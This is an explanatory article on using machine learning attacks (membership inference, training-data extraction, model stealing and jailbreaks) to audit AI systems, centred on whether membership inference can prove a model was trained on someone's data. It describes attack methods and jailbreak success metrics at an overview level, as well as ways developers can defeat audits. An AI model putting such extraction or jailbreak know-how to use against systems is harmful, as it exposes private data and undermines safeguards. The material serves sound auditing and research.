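# Machine Learning Attacks Used to Audit AI Systems

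## What are these attacks, and what changes when an auditor uses one?

A machine learning system gets its behavior from examples. Its developer runs a training procedure on a large collection of data, such as photographs, hospital records or web pages. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the model does well on those examples. Outsiders can rarely inspect the trained model. Many companies offer a model only as an online service, so customers can send inputs and receive outputs but can't see the parameters or the training data.

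Over the past decade, researchers in adversarial machine learning have developed ways to get at what the company withholds, four of which matter here. Membership inference uses a model's behavior to estimate whether a given item was in its training data. Data extraction gets a model to output items from its training data. Model extraction, also called model stealing, uses a model's answers to reconstruct the model or build a working imitation of it. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse.

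Researchers mostly presented these techniques as dangers, but people can also use them to answer questions about systems they do not control. An artist may want to know whether a company used her pictures, and a regulator may want to know whether a chatbot gives out private addresses. An auditor is anyone outside the developer's control who tests a system to hold the developer to account, whether a regulator, a journalist, a researcher, a campaign group or a party to a lawsuit.

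### The four attacks and their threat models

Security researchers judge an attack against a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An important part of this is the attacker's access to the system. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its parameters, and gray-box access lies in between. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its attack taxonomy that black-box access also varies, because only some services return probabilities with each answer.

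*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who has someone's record and black-box access to a model, and who tries to determine whether the record was in the training data. The answer alone can do harm. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data learns the diagnosis. The attack works because models often behave differently on their training data than on new data. To learn this difference, Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models", stand-ins for the target whose training data they chose themselves. They then trained another model to distinguish outputs on training data from outputs on new data. Against models they built from 10,000 retail records with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, the attack's median accuracy was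 94% and 74% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

Data extraction recovers training text without starting from a known record. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, a text-generating model from OpenAI. Their attacker has black-box access, including the probabilities the model assigns to words, and wants any training text, preferably private text. The attack exploits memorization, which occurs when a model encodes a training item in a way that allows a near-exact copy to be recovered. The researchers called a string "k-eidetic memorized" if they could extract it and it appeared in at most k training documents, so a smaller k is more worrying. They generated many text samples, ranked them by signs of memorization, and selected 1,800 candidates. Just over 600 were verbatim training text, and one contained a person's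 name, address and phone number. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later extended the attack to a commercial product and reported that $200 worth of queries to ChatGPT yielded over 10,000 memorized passages.

In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model itself. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a customer who pays per query and wants a copy that agrees with the original on close to 100% of inputs. The customer may want to stop paying, look for traces of the training data in the copy, or study a spam filter in order to get past it. A simple model such as a logistic regression, which weighs d input features to produce a probability, has d + 1 unknown numbers. Each answer with a precise confidence value supplies one equation, so the attacker can solve for these numbers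 with about d + 1 queries. A decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) takes more work, but 1,150 queries to the BigML service reproduced one for credit data, and the copy matched the original on every input tested. For large neural networks, an attacker usually has to settle for a surrogate model, an imitation that behaves much like the original.

Jailbreaks have a vaguer goal. The attacker is an ordinary user with black-box access, and the attack succeeds if the model complies. A grader, which may be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another model, decides what counts as compliance. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that this rate has no clear meaning without a threat model that states which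 outputs count as undesirable, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and under what conditions the attacker works. They write that many studies go from a loose idea of "safety" to a table of rates without defining a threat model.

### What an auditor needs that an attacker does not

An attacker can be wrong often and still profit. About two thirds of the 1,800 candidates from GPT-2 were not verbatim training text. A thief looking for phone numbers would hardly mind, since trying a wrong number takes little effort. But an auditor who accused a company based on the same list would be wrong about two times out of three. Carlini and colleagues could identify the real cases because GPT-2's creators helped them check. An auditor often has to work without such help, and also has to stay within the law.

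The auditor also has to convince a third party, which means ruling out innocent explanations. The innocent explanation, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, might be that the developer never used this text and the model has only learned from others like it. An early example is a 2008 forensics paper by Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, to which NIST traces membership inference. It tested whether one person's DNA was in a sample from many people. At each genetic marker, the test measured how far the person's value Y lay from a reference population's average P and from the mixture's value M. Over hundreds of thousands of markers, |Y − P| − |Y − M| should average about zero if the person is not in the mixture and be positive on average if they are. The test worked even for people who had contributed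 less than 0.1% of the DNA.

The method depends, however, on a reference population of the same ancestry as the mixture and the person. With the wrong comparison group, an innocent person can look like a contributor. An auditor who tests a model for a particular book similarly needs comparable books that the developer certainly did not use. The same 2008 paper also showed that pooled statistics from genetic studies do not hide who took part, so its method served as both a forensic tool and a privacy attack.

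Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, explicitly replaced the attacker of earlier work with an "auditor" acting for a user who suspects that a company trained on his messages. They had the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in mind. This changed the design of the test. The auditor gets a ranked list of words without probabilities, can send only a limited number of queries, and may not know exactly which messages the company took. The auditor therefore tests all of a user's writing together, focusing on relatively rare words, which a model ranks noticeably higher when they appear in a context from its training data.

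The company under test has reason to resist, and the defenses it needs against criminals also work against auditors. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) observe in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that a system cannot distinguish an attacker with a human rights concern from one with something to hide. A provider can cap the number of queries, return less detail with each answer, or ban users who look suspicious. NIST lists all of these as defenses and acknowledges that some usage restrictions may limit positive uses.

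An auditor and an attacker may define success differently when they copy a model. Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, distinguish a copy that does the original's task equally well from one that reproduces the original's decisions as faithfully as possible. The first is enough for someone who wants a free product. An auditor looking for discrimination needs the second, because a copy that corrected the original's errors would hide the evidence.

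The review *AI auditing* (2024) found that audits by civil society groups, like those by journalists, often have significant impact, frequently through legal action. A finding may lead to a fine, a court judgment or news coverage, and a mistaken one harms the company and then the auditor's credibility. For membership inference in particular, *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) calls the evidentiary reliability limited and contested.

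### Error rates

A membership test gives each item a score and flags the items that score above a threshold chosen by the tester. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 books, of which 1,000 were in the training data. The invented figures below show how the choice of threshold affects the results.

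| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 10% | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| Strict | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 9 | 85% |

With the lenient threshold, the auditor finds twelve times as many of the books the developer used, but most of the accusations are false. The last column also depends on how many of the tested books the developer used, which the auditor usually does not know. If the developer had used half of them, 86% of the accusations under the lenient threshold would have been correct, with the same error rates.

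Researchers often summarize a test's performance across all thresholds with one number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Song and Shmatikov reported an AUC close to 0.9 for a model trained on the Reddit comments of more than 4,000 users. This is a strong result, but the AUC alone does not show how many false accusations the test makes.

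Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that a test's average accuracy can be badly misleading. They applied a simple and popular test to an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members, and it was right 60% of the time. Yet at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified none of the members. Of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were, while the 1% it rated least likely were all non-members. The test was therefore useless as evidence that a company had trained on a particular image, though a company might have used it as evidence that it had not.

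Conversely, a test that perfectly identifies 0.1% of members and guesses about everyone else has an AUC barely above 0.5, although its confident findings are all correct. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or less. Their advice was for privacy attacks, but it probably suits evidence in court even better.

### Repeated tries and failed attempts

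Attackers can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this comes to about 63%. A patient user will probably get through in an afternoon with a jailbreak that works once in a hundred times. This assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model refuses a certain request every time, repeating it achieves nothing. An auditor who checks 100 innocent texts with a false positive rate of 1% has the same 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

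A successful attack is more conclusive evidence than a failed one. Once a model has output a stranger's phone number, no number of clean tests afterwards can show that it was incapable of doing so. A failed attack shows only that this attempt failed, and someone with a better method may still succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, identifies no risks, the risks are not necessarily low, particularly if the testers had limited access or resources. NIST similarly warns that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, money or luck could do.

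An auditor still has to check that an attack succeeded. They can compare an extracted passage with its source or read a jailbroken answer, but a flag from a membership test is only a statistical guess, subject to the test's false positive rate.

Failed attacks also provide evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much evidence a clean result, meaning no harmful output, provides on a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the public AdvBench set. The calculation compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, because a model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts still has a 59% chance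 of a clean result, by the formula above. A clean result is therefore good evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur also finds that it provides almost no evidence about whether any method at all could produce the harmful output, however many prompts the benchmark has.

### Attacks for public ends

The argument that attacks can serve the public predates most of the chatbots they now target. In 2020, Albert and colleagues suggested that membership inference could help people find out whether a facial recognition company had used their photograph, and so whether they could sue. They added that when a lender uses a black-box model, retrieving the model may be one of the only ways to learn whether race or gender affects the lender's decisions. They worried that research on defenses would block these uses without anyone having decided that it should.

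A follow-up study, *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021), examined the attitudes of researchers in the field. It covered 91 papers on attacks and defenses, 88 of which included the broader impact statement that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required in 2020. Of these statements, 62 treated robustness, meaning resistance to attack, as good in itself, whatever the system was for. The study also concludes that most of these researchers regard attackers as bad and defenders as good. The evidence for this is weaker, since only 38 statements expressed that view, 8 rejected it and 42 gave no clear answer. The sample included work on model stealing but not membership inference, so the study is a better guide to the field's general attitude than to the views of privacy researchers.

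*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating attacks as neutral tools and the adversary as a possible ally, provided that the work introduces no new kinds of harm to society. One example is altering photographs imperceptibly so that image generators cannot convincingly edit them. The proposal centers on evasion (changing inputs to fool a model) and poisoning (tampering with its training data). Both interfere with a system, whereas an audit tries to learn something about it, so the proposal offers little guidance on standards of proof.

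Researchers who build audit tools still acknowledge that the tools can be used for attacks. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) presents a method for data owners who suspect unauthorized training, and describes it as dual-use because the same mechanism may expose private information. Its experiments used only public datasets and synthetic text.

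## Can membership inference prove that a model was trained on someone's data?

An author who believes that a company trained a chatbot on her novel has to convince someone else, often a judge. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, call what she needs a "training data proof". Many researchers have proposed using membership inference to provide this proof. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't do so for large commercial models, the ones people most want to test, and that better attacks won't change this. Their argument concerns the false positive rate.

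### The missing comparison

Let x be the novel, f the finished model and D the data that the developer collected. Researchers usually state the null hypothesis as "x was not in the training set", but Zhang and colleagues point out that this is too vague to test. It covers every model that anyone could have trained without x, including models trained on near-copies of x. To make it precise, they imagine that D includes x and that the developer flips a fair coin just before training, removing only x if it lands heads. The null hypothesis, H0, is then that f was trained on D without x, and the alternative, H1, is that f was trained on D with x. Real collections can lose documents in a similar way, such as when a web crawler misses a page or a copyright filter drops a book.

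The auditor then needs a test statistic T(f, x), a number that she computes from the model's behavior on x. The usual choice is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, so that a low loss suggests familiarity. She also chooses a rejection region S, such as all losses below a certain threshold, and accuses the developer if T falls inside it. The false positive rate is then

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | H0].

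In this formula, the novel stays fixed and the model varies, because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The formula gives the share of models that would still have a suspiciously low loss on the novel if the developer trained many models without it.

In a laboratory, researchers can measure how often a membership inference test is wrong by training many small models with and without an item and counting the test's errors. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for ChatGPT. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and even if they did, they would have to pay to train a very large model many times. Since they can't sample from the null hypothesis, in which the model was trained without the item, they can't put an upper limit on the false positive rate. The tests may usually be right, but an auditor can't show how often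 they are wrong, which leaves the developer with plausible deniability.

The argument does not apply where the tester controls the training, as when researchers use membership inference to check a privacy defense.

### Substitutes for the missing models

Auditors have looked for other ways to estimate the false positive rate. Most often, they run the test on texts that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date when data collection ended, because the developer can't have used them. If the test flags few of these texts, the auditor reports a low false positive rate.

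This calculation averages over many texts with a single model, but the formula above requires an average over many models with a single text. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which the two differ widely. Suppose that, because of randomness in training, models trained without x have a loss of 0 on x half the time and a loss of 1 the other half, while the loss on every newer text is 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 will wrongly identify x as training data half the time, but an auditor who checks the test on the newer texts will measure a false positive rate of zero.

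The more practical difficulty is distribution shift, meaning that newer texts differ from older ones in ways unrelated to training. Newer texts mention later events and products, and their topics and style may have changed. A model's outputs may therefore differ between older and newer texts even if the developer trained it on neither.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell members from non-members in eight published benchmarks for membership tests on large models, without querying any model. Their "blind" classifiers used only clues in the text (or, for images, the captions), such as dates, word counts and rare phrases. On all eight benchmarks, they scored higher than the best published attack. Five of the results are below.

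| Benchmark | Source of the non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages on later events | True positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers | Papers from the month after the cutoff | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
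| arXiv, one month of papers | Papers from the month after the cutoff | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Images with captions translated into English | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Very crude methods were often enough. The members in WikiMIA are Wikipedia pages from before 2017, and the non-members are from after the start of 2023. Checking only the latest date in each text identified 52.3% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, which beat the best attack. For the book benchmark, Das and colleagues worried that their classifier was picking up character names and authors' habits, so they repeated the experiment with no author appearing in both the training and test sets. The AUC fell to 0.803, still far above chance.

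Some of the margins are small, and a blind classifier's success doesn't show that the attacks learned nothing from the models. But if a classifier that only counts words reaches the same score without using the model, the score isn't evidence that the attack detected training data. A high AUC on one of these benchmarks may reflect only the age of the texts, so it doesn't show that an auditor's method works.

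Researchers have responded by building "debiased" comparison sets. One proposal takes possible members from just before the cutoff and non-members from just after it. In the arXiv version, the possible members are scientific papers from February 2023 and the non-members are papers from March. Das and colleagues found that the groups still differ. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a file name linked to a conference with a deadline that month. But these words only help to identify non-members, and both the attack and the blind classifier were barely better than chance at identifying members (fourth row of the table).

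Zhang and colleagues accept that careful matching can reduce distribution shift, but they have other objections. The method works only for material published shortly before a cutoff, so it can't help a novelist whose book came out ten years ago. Some of the supposed non-members may also have been in the training data, since developers' stated cutoffs can be inaccurate and OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include some later material. Finally, the test may miss older material that the developer did use. For example, a developer with an April 2023 cutoff may have last copied a particular newspaper's site in 2022. A test on the newspaper's articles from April 2023 would then find nothing, even if the developer had used thousands of older ones. A model is also more likely to memorize the older articles, because other sites have had time to copy them.

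Another approach, dataset inference, avoids dates and compares a published text with unpublished versions of it, such as a newspaper's drafts of an article. If the published version was chosen at random from equally good versions, a model trained on none of them should not systematically predict it better than the others. But final versions tend to be more polished than drafts, and a model may predict them better for that reason alone.

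Even perfectly matched drafts can produce a false positive, because a model can learn about the published version from other texts. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented history of Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the first book might just as easily have been "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". An auditor could replace every "Harry Potter" in the book with "Leo Osborne" and see which version the model predicts better. Now suppose the developer had removed every excerpt from the books, as the law might require, and trained only on openly licensed text such as Wikipedia. The model would still predict the Harry Potter version much better, because Wikipedia has many pages about him and none about Leo Osborne. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the book.

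Publishing the book changed other pages on the web, and the model learned from those pages. A fair comparison would require rewriting every review, fan site and news story to mention Leo Osborne, and then retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues see the same weakness in a real lawsuit, in which authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books as evidence that OpenAI had trained on them. A model could learn to summarize the books from their Wikipedia pages.

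More recent work tries to measure distribution shift instead of removing it. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) audits models pretrained on many tables of data. It runs the same test, with the same data, on the suspect model and on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. Any accuracy the test achieves on the blind model must come from differences between the datasets, so only the additional accuracy on the suspect model counts as evidence.

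This is an improvement, and auditors should probably use such a control whenever they can. The control is harder to apply to chatbots, because the auditor would need a comparably capable model that certainly was not trained on the disputed text. It also doesn't solve the Harry Potter problem. If the suspect model learned from reviews of a book and the blind model did not, the test will find a difference even though neither developer trained on the book.

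### The O'Reilly books

In April 2025, the AI Disclosures Project published *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), which used membership inference to make a public accusation. The study tested OpenAI's models on 34 copyrighted books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. Some of the text was free to read online, and the rest was behind a paywall.

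The researchers used DE-COP, which works like a multiple-choice quiz. The model is given a passage from a book alongside paraphrases of it and has to pick the original. A model trained on the book should do this more often than one that wasn't. The researchers then checked whether books published before the model's training cutoff scored higher than books published after it. For GPT-4o on the paywalled text, the AUC was 0.82, meaning that an older book outscored a newer one in 82% of the possible pairings. The earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo recognized the free samples relatively better than the paywalled text, the opposite of what one would expect from a model trained on paywalled books.

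This is the same later-dated comparison, and Zhang and colleagues list DE-COP among the methods with that weakness. Das and colleagues also expected the book benchmark released with DE-COP to have the same flaws as BookMIA, though they did not test it. To control for changes in language over time, the O'Reilly researchers gave the same quiz to GPT-4o Mini, a much smaller model with the same cutoff, and it showed no recognition of either the free or the paywalled text. If the older books were easier to recognize just because of how they were written, the smaller model should also have done better on them.

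This check makes the result more credible than an AUC alone would, but it isn't conclusive, because a small model may be unable to use differences in wording that a larger one can. The ideal control would be a model as capable as GPT-4o that wasn't trained on the books, but no such model is available.

The small sample is a bigger concern. Only 5 of the 34 books came out after the cutoff, and parts of two of those had been available earlier. The confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.60 to 0.96, so the data fit anything from weak to near-perfect recognition. Five books are also too few to estimate how often the test makes false accusations. Even if it had wrongly flagged none of them, its false positive rate could be as high as 45%, since a test with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all five. Rosenblat and colleagues also have a conflict of interest, because one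 of them, Tim O'Reilly, founded the company that publishes the books.

The project nevertheless announced the study under an unhedged headline, SSRC's *New Research Reveals OpenAI’s Models Trained on Non-Public Copyrighted Content* (2025). The evidence only gives good reason to suspect that GPT-4o's training data included paywalled O'Reilly text, and to ask OpenAI about it. It doesn't establish that OpenAI used any particular book. It also can't show where the text came from, since a model might have learned passages from copies or quotations elsewhere on the web.

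### In front of a judge

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) consider how a company could answer membership inference evidence in court, which OpenAI did not have to do with the O'Reilly study. They imagine a trial in which an auditor accuses a company of training on private data, and they give the auditor every advantage: full access to the model, unlimited queries and a dataset much like the company's own. She gives the judge a list of items that her test flagged, with evidence that the test rarely makes mistakes. The judge shows the list to the company and invites a reply.

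The company responds by collecting items that closely resemble those on the list but that everyone agrees it can't have used, for instance because they are newer than the model. It then asks the judge to run the auditor's test on them. If the test flags many of these items too, the judge dismisses the case. The company doesn't need to know how the test works.

This defense worked very well in Rezaei and Liu's experiments. They found lookalikes in public datasets, created them with a generative model, or slightly altered items that were not in the training data. The false positive rate on these lookalikes was up to several thousand times higher than on the dataset as a whole. A judge might reasonably give less weight to the altered items, which no one would come across in ordinary life, but lookalikes from the other two sources are harder to dismiss.

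This happens because a neural network converts each item into an internal representation and computes its answer from that. Two items with nearly the same representation get nearly the same answer, so a test that relies on the answers has trouble telling them apart. Some newer tests also train extra models for comparison, but in these experiments they too tended to give similar scores to similar items.

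Forensic scientists have dealt with similar problems. Ordinary DNA matching, like the 2008 test for DNA mixtures, needs a comparison group of the right ancestry. In early studies of firearms examiners, the examiners had to match ammunition to a gun, and the right gun was always among the candidates. When researchers dropped that guarantee, the false positive rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5%. Membership inference tests typically have the same guarantee, since the true members are always in the pool.

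Rezaei and Liu conclude that the attacks are better at identifying a group of similar items that the model has memorized than at identifying which of those items it was trained on. Identifying the group is enough for some complaints. A woman who objects to a face recognition company using her photographs does not need to prove which one it used, as long as the similar photographs are all of her. Rezaei and Liu would also let an investigator use the attacks to decide where to look for further evidence, but they would not let a prosecutor rely on the attacks alone.

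A company may also prepare its defense before anyone accuses it, by rewriting texts before training on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) imagine a similar court case with a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge who can't see the training data. The prosecutor submits a text, access to the model and a membership score, and the judge must set a threshold above which the score counts as proof. The developer may rewrite its training texts in any way that preserves their meaning. Ertan and colleagues argue that a test is only suitable as court evidence if such rewriting barely changes its score.

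To see whether existing tests meet that requirement, they fine-tuned (further trained) a small language model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, on five collections of text, including scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. They used three versions of the texts: the originals, paraphrases by a language model that kept the facts and structure, and paraphrases with the structure and facts such as names, numbers and dates removed. For each version, they ran nine tests of whether the model had been trained on the original texts. One of the nine, a blind word-counting classifier included as a control, scored close to 0.5 throughout, so distribution shift can't account for the results.

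With the lighter form of fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, the other eight tests averaged an AUC of about 0.68 on the original texts. Paraphrasing reduced it to about 0.58, and removing the facts reduced it to about 0.53. The best test compares the suspect model's predictions with those of a second model. On scientific papers, at a 1% false positive rate, it found 20% of the members when the developer had trained on the originals, 7.7% after paraphrasing, and 1.3%, hardly better than chance, after the facts were removed. Paraphrasing did not make the models less useful. Three AI judges gave the models trained on paraphrased texts an average score of 52.8 on questions about the material, compared with 49.5 for those trained on the originals.

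Ertan and colleagues acknowledge that the defense has limits. When they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters, the tests still had an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 after paraphrasing. They respond that the scores shift enough to make any fixed threshold unreliable, which is plausible but weaker than claiming that the evidence disappears. One could also object that the test results were literally correct, because the developer had not trained on the exact text. That doesn't help a copyright holder much, since the developer would still have copied her book in order to paraphrase it. Whether training on the paraphrase infringes her rights is a legal question that the experiment can't settle.

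The company can also dispute a correct accusation after it is made. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model owner can construct a "proof of repudiation", a plausible account of the model's training in which the disputed item plays no part. The method builds on earlier work on "forgeability", which showed that different training data can lead to practically the same model. Experiments suggest that owners can construct these proofs efficiently in practice. The paper concludes that an attacker can't "go-to-court" with a membership prediction.

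So a company can plausibly deny even a true finding. But a proof of repudiation shows only that the model could have been produced without the item, not that it was. A court can ask for more, including the company's training logs, emails between engineers and testimony under oath. A company that invents a training history for a court takes a serious legal risk. According to Ertan and colleagues, the decision in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US copyright case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's own admissions, and the court considered no technical analysis of the model. A membership test may therefore be most useful early in a dispute, as a reason to demand such records. The test matters far more where a company admits nothing and no court can compel it to.

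### How often is a flag right?

Even an auditor with reliable error rates would need to know how common members are among the items she tests, as the earlier example of 10,000 books showed. Let p be that share. The proportion of flags that are correct, known as the precision, is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR is the true positive rate. Take a case in which 10% of the candidates are members and the test finds 10% of them. Among 10,000 candidates there are 1,000 members, and the test flags 100. At a false positive rate of 1% it also flags 90 of the 9,000 non-members, so a flag is right about 53% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1% it flags only 9 non-members, and a flag is right about 92% of the time. To reach 95%, the auditor would need a false positive rate of about 0.06%.

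Before the test, the odds that a candidate is a member are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by TPR/FPR, which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. If the company can show that the false positive rate among close lookalikes is also 10%, equal to the true positive rate, the multiplier is 1 and the flag gives the judge no evidence about which of the lookalikes the company used.

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) applied this formula to published results for 13 influential attacks on classification models, which sort inputs into categories. They assumed that 10% of the candidates were members and called an attack reliable if at least 95% of its flags would then be correct. Only 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset passed. The assumed share of members, p, matters a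 great deal. On one set of images, the original attack by Shokri and colleagues had a precision of 97% when half of the tested items were members, but its precision drops to 78% when 10% are.

Some of the combinations failed only because the original papers had not reported enough numbers, so 16 out of 61 is probably a little too low. But some of the passes are unimpressive. One attack qualified with perfect precision after identifying a single member. Many of the attacks also had easy targets. Of the 37 combinations Jebreel and colleagues could check, 27 used a model that was more than 10 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data, and such models are known to be easier to attack. When the researchers also required a competitive model and a reasonable amount of computing, no attack met all their conditions, though a well-funded litigant may not care how much computing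 an attack takes. The review covers classifiers, so it offers only indirect evidence about chatbots.

The best recent tests do much better than this average. Carlini and colleagues' 2021 likelihood-ratio attack met the review's precision requirement on four of five datasets. Niu, Yun and colleagues improved on it in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026). They train many reference models, half with the disputed item and half without it, and measure how much better the suspect model's behavior fits the first group than the second. Because some items are easy for any model, they then compare this result with those for other items that the developer did not use. Each comparison produces a p-value, a measure of how surprising the difference would be if the item were not a member. The method combines the p-values into one score and uses a formula to set the threshold for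 a chosen false positive rate, so it does not need a separate set of known non-members. In their experiments, the actual false positive rate stayed at or below the chosen one.

With 254 reference models on CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, the test found 16.8% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. If 10% of the candidates were members, more than 99% of those it flagged would be members. Membership inference can therefore identify some members with confidence in the right conditions, contrary to a common complaint, although it still misses most of them.

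However, Zhang and colleagues say an outsider can't meet those conditions. The reference models trained without the item are samples from the null hypothesis. Niu and colleagues assume that the auditor can train these models on the same kind of data the developer used, with the same architecture and training algorithm. A regulator with legal powers might be able to do that for a hospital's diagnostic model, but an author can't do it for GPT-4o.

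### Planting the evidence in advance

Zhang and colleagues do think a training data proof can be sound if the data owner supplies the randomness herself. Before publishing an article, she draws a random string, called a canary, from a large set X of possible strings. She hides it in the page, for example in the HTML code, where a web crawler will find it but a reader won't. Later she calculates the model's loss on every string in X. If her canary is among the k strings with the lowest loss, she concludes that the developer trained on the page.

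If she accuses the developer only when her canary ranks in the top k of the |X| strings in the set, the test's false positive rate is at most k/|X|. With 1,000 strings and a cutoff of 10, the rate is at most 1%. To see why, suppose the developer never used the canary. At most 10 of the 1,000 strings can rank in the model's top 10. She drew her string at random and the draw had no influence on the model, so the chance that she drew one of those 10 is at most 10 in 1,000.

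This holds for any model, even one that happens to favor certain strings, because the owner would have to draw one of those strings by chance. She doesn't need to know anything about the training data or train a model. She can also make the test much stricter by using a random nine-digit number, which has a billion possible values. Requiring the true number to rank first would make the chance of a false accusation one in a billion, though with so many candidates she would estimate the rank from a random sample. If she instead requires two separately drawn canaries to both rank in the top 1%, the false accusation rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

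The bound holds only if the owner draws the canary uniformly at random and the model is independent of the draw unless the developer trained on the canary. The second condition failed for Harry Potter. People won't write reviews or build fan sites about a meaningless string that nobody reads, so it shouldn't appear elsewhere on the web. It could still appear elsewhere if another site copied the whole page, including the code. The test would then show that the developer trained on a copy of the page, but not that the developer took it from the owner.

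A court would also need to know that the owner drew the string beforehand, because someone who picked it after seeing a model's rankings could make any model appear to have been trained on it. The owner could show this by depositing the canary and the list of alternatives with a notary before publication. She should also decide in advance how many canaries to test and report every result, because the risk of a false alarm grows with each canary, as it does with each text an auditor checks.

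A planted canary also makes repudiation less convincing. The company could still present a training history that omits the canary, but it would then be asking the judge to believe it was a coincidence that its model ranked the string the owner had drawn from a billion above the others.

Copyright traps are an earlier version of the same idea. Authors hide specially made text in their works and later test whether a model was trained on it. Zhang and colleagues note that the original proposal did not use a ranking and gave no limit on the false positive rate. The random draw and the rank test would supply that limit.

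Watermarking spreads the signal across the whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software that writes or rewrites the text slightly favors the green ones. Readers shouldn't notice, but a model trained on the text may pick up the preference. The owner then counts the green words in the model's output. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a short passage has 28 green words, when about 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of getting that many by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion. As with canaries, if the developer never used the text, the model could match the owner's secret choice only by chance.

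According to Zhang and colleagues, such a test can detect a watermark with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carries it. A company's confidential documents could easily exceed that share of a fine-tuning dataset, but a novelist's books would make up far less of a web-scale collection. The novelist would also have to let software adjust her wording, which many writers would refuse. Ertan and colleagues add that repeated paraphrasing can remove watermarks.

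Canaries have practical weaknesses too. Developers clean web pages before training on them, and cleaning is likely to remove a random string hidden in HTML code. A model trained on a string only once may not learn it well enough to rank it highly. A canary that fails the test is therefore poor evidence that the developer did not train on the page. The owner also needs the probabilities behind the model's answers to calculate the loss, and only some services provide them.

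The main drawback of canaries is that the owner has to add them before the developer collects the data. A newspaper or book publisher can add a canary to each new article or e-book, but not to copies that developers have already collected. For those works, the only proof that Zhang and colleagues consider sound is getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word.

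## What does it show when a model reproduces a protected text?

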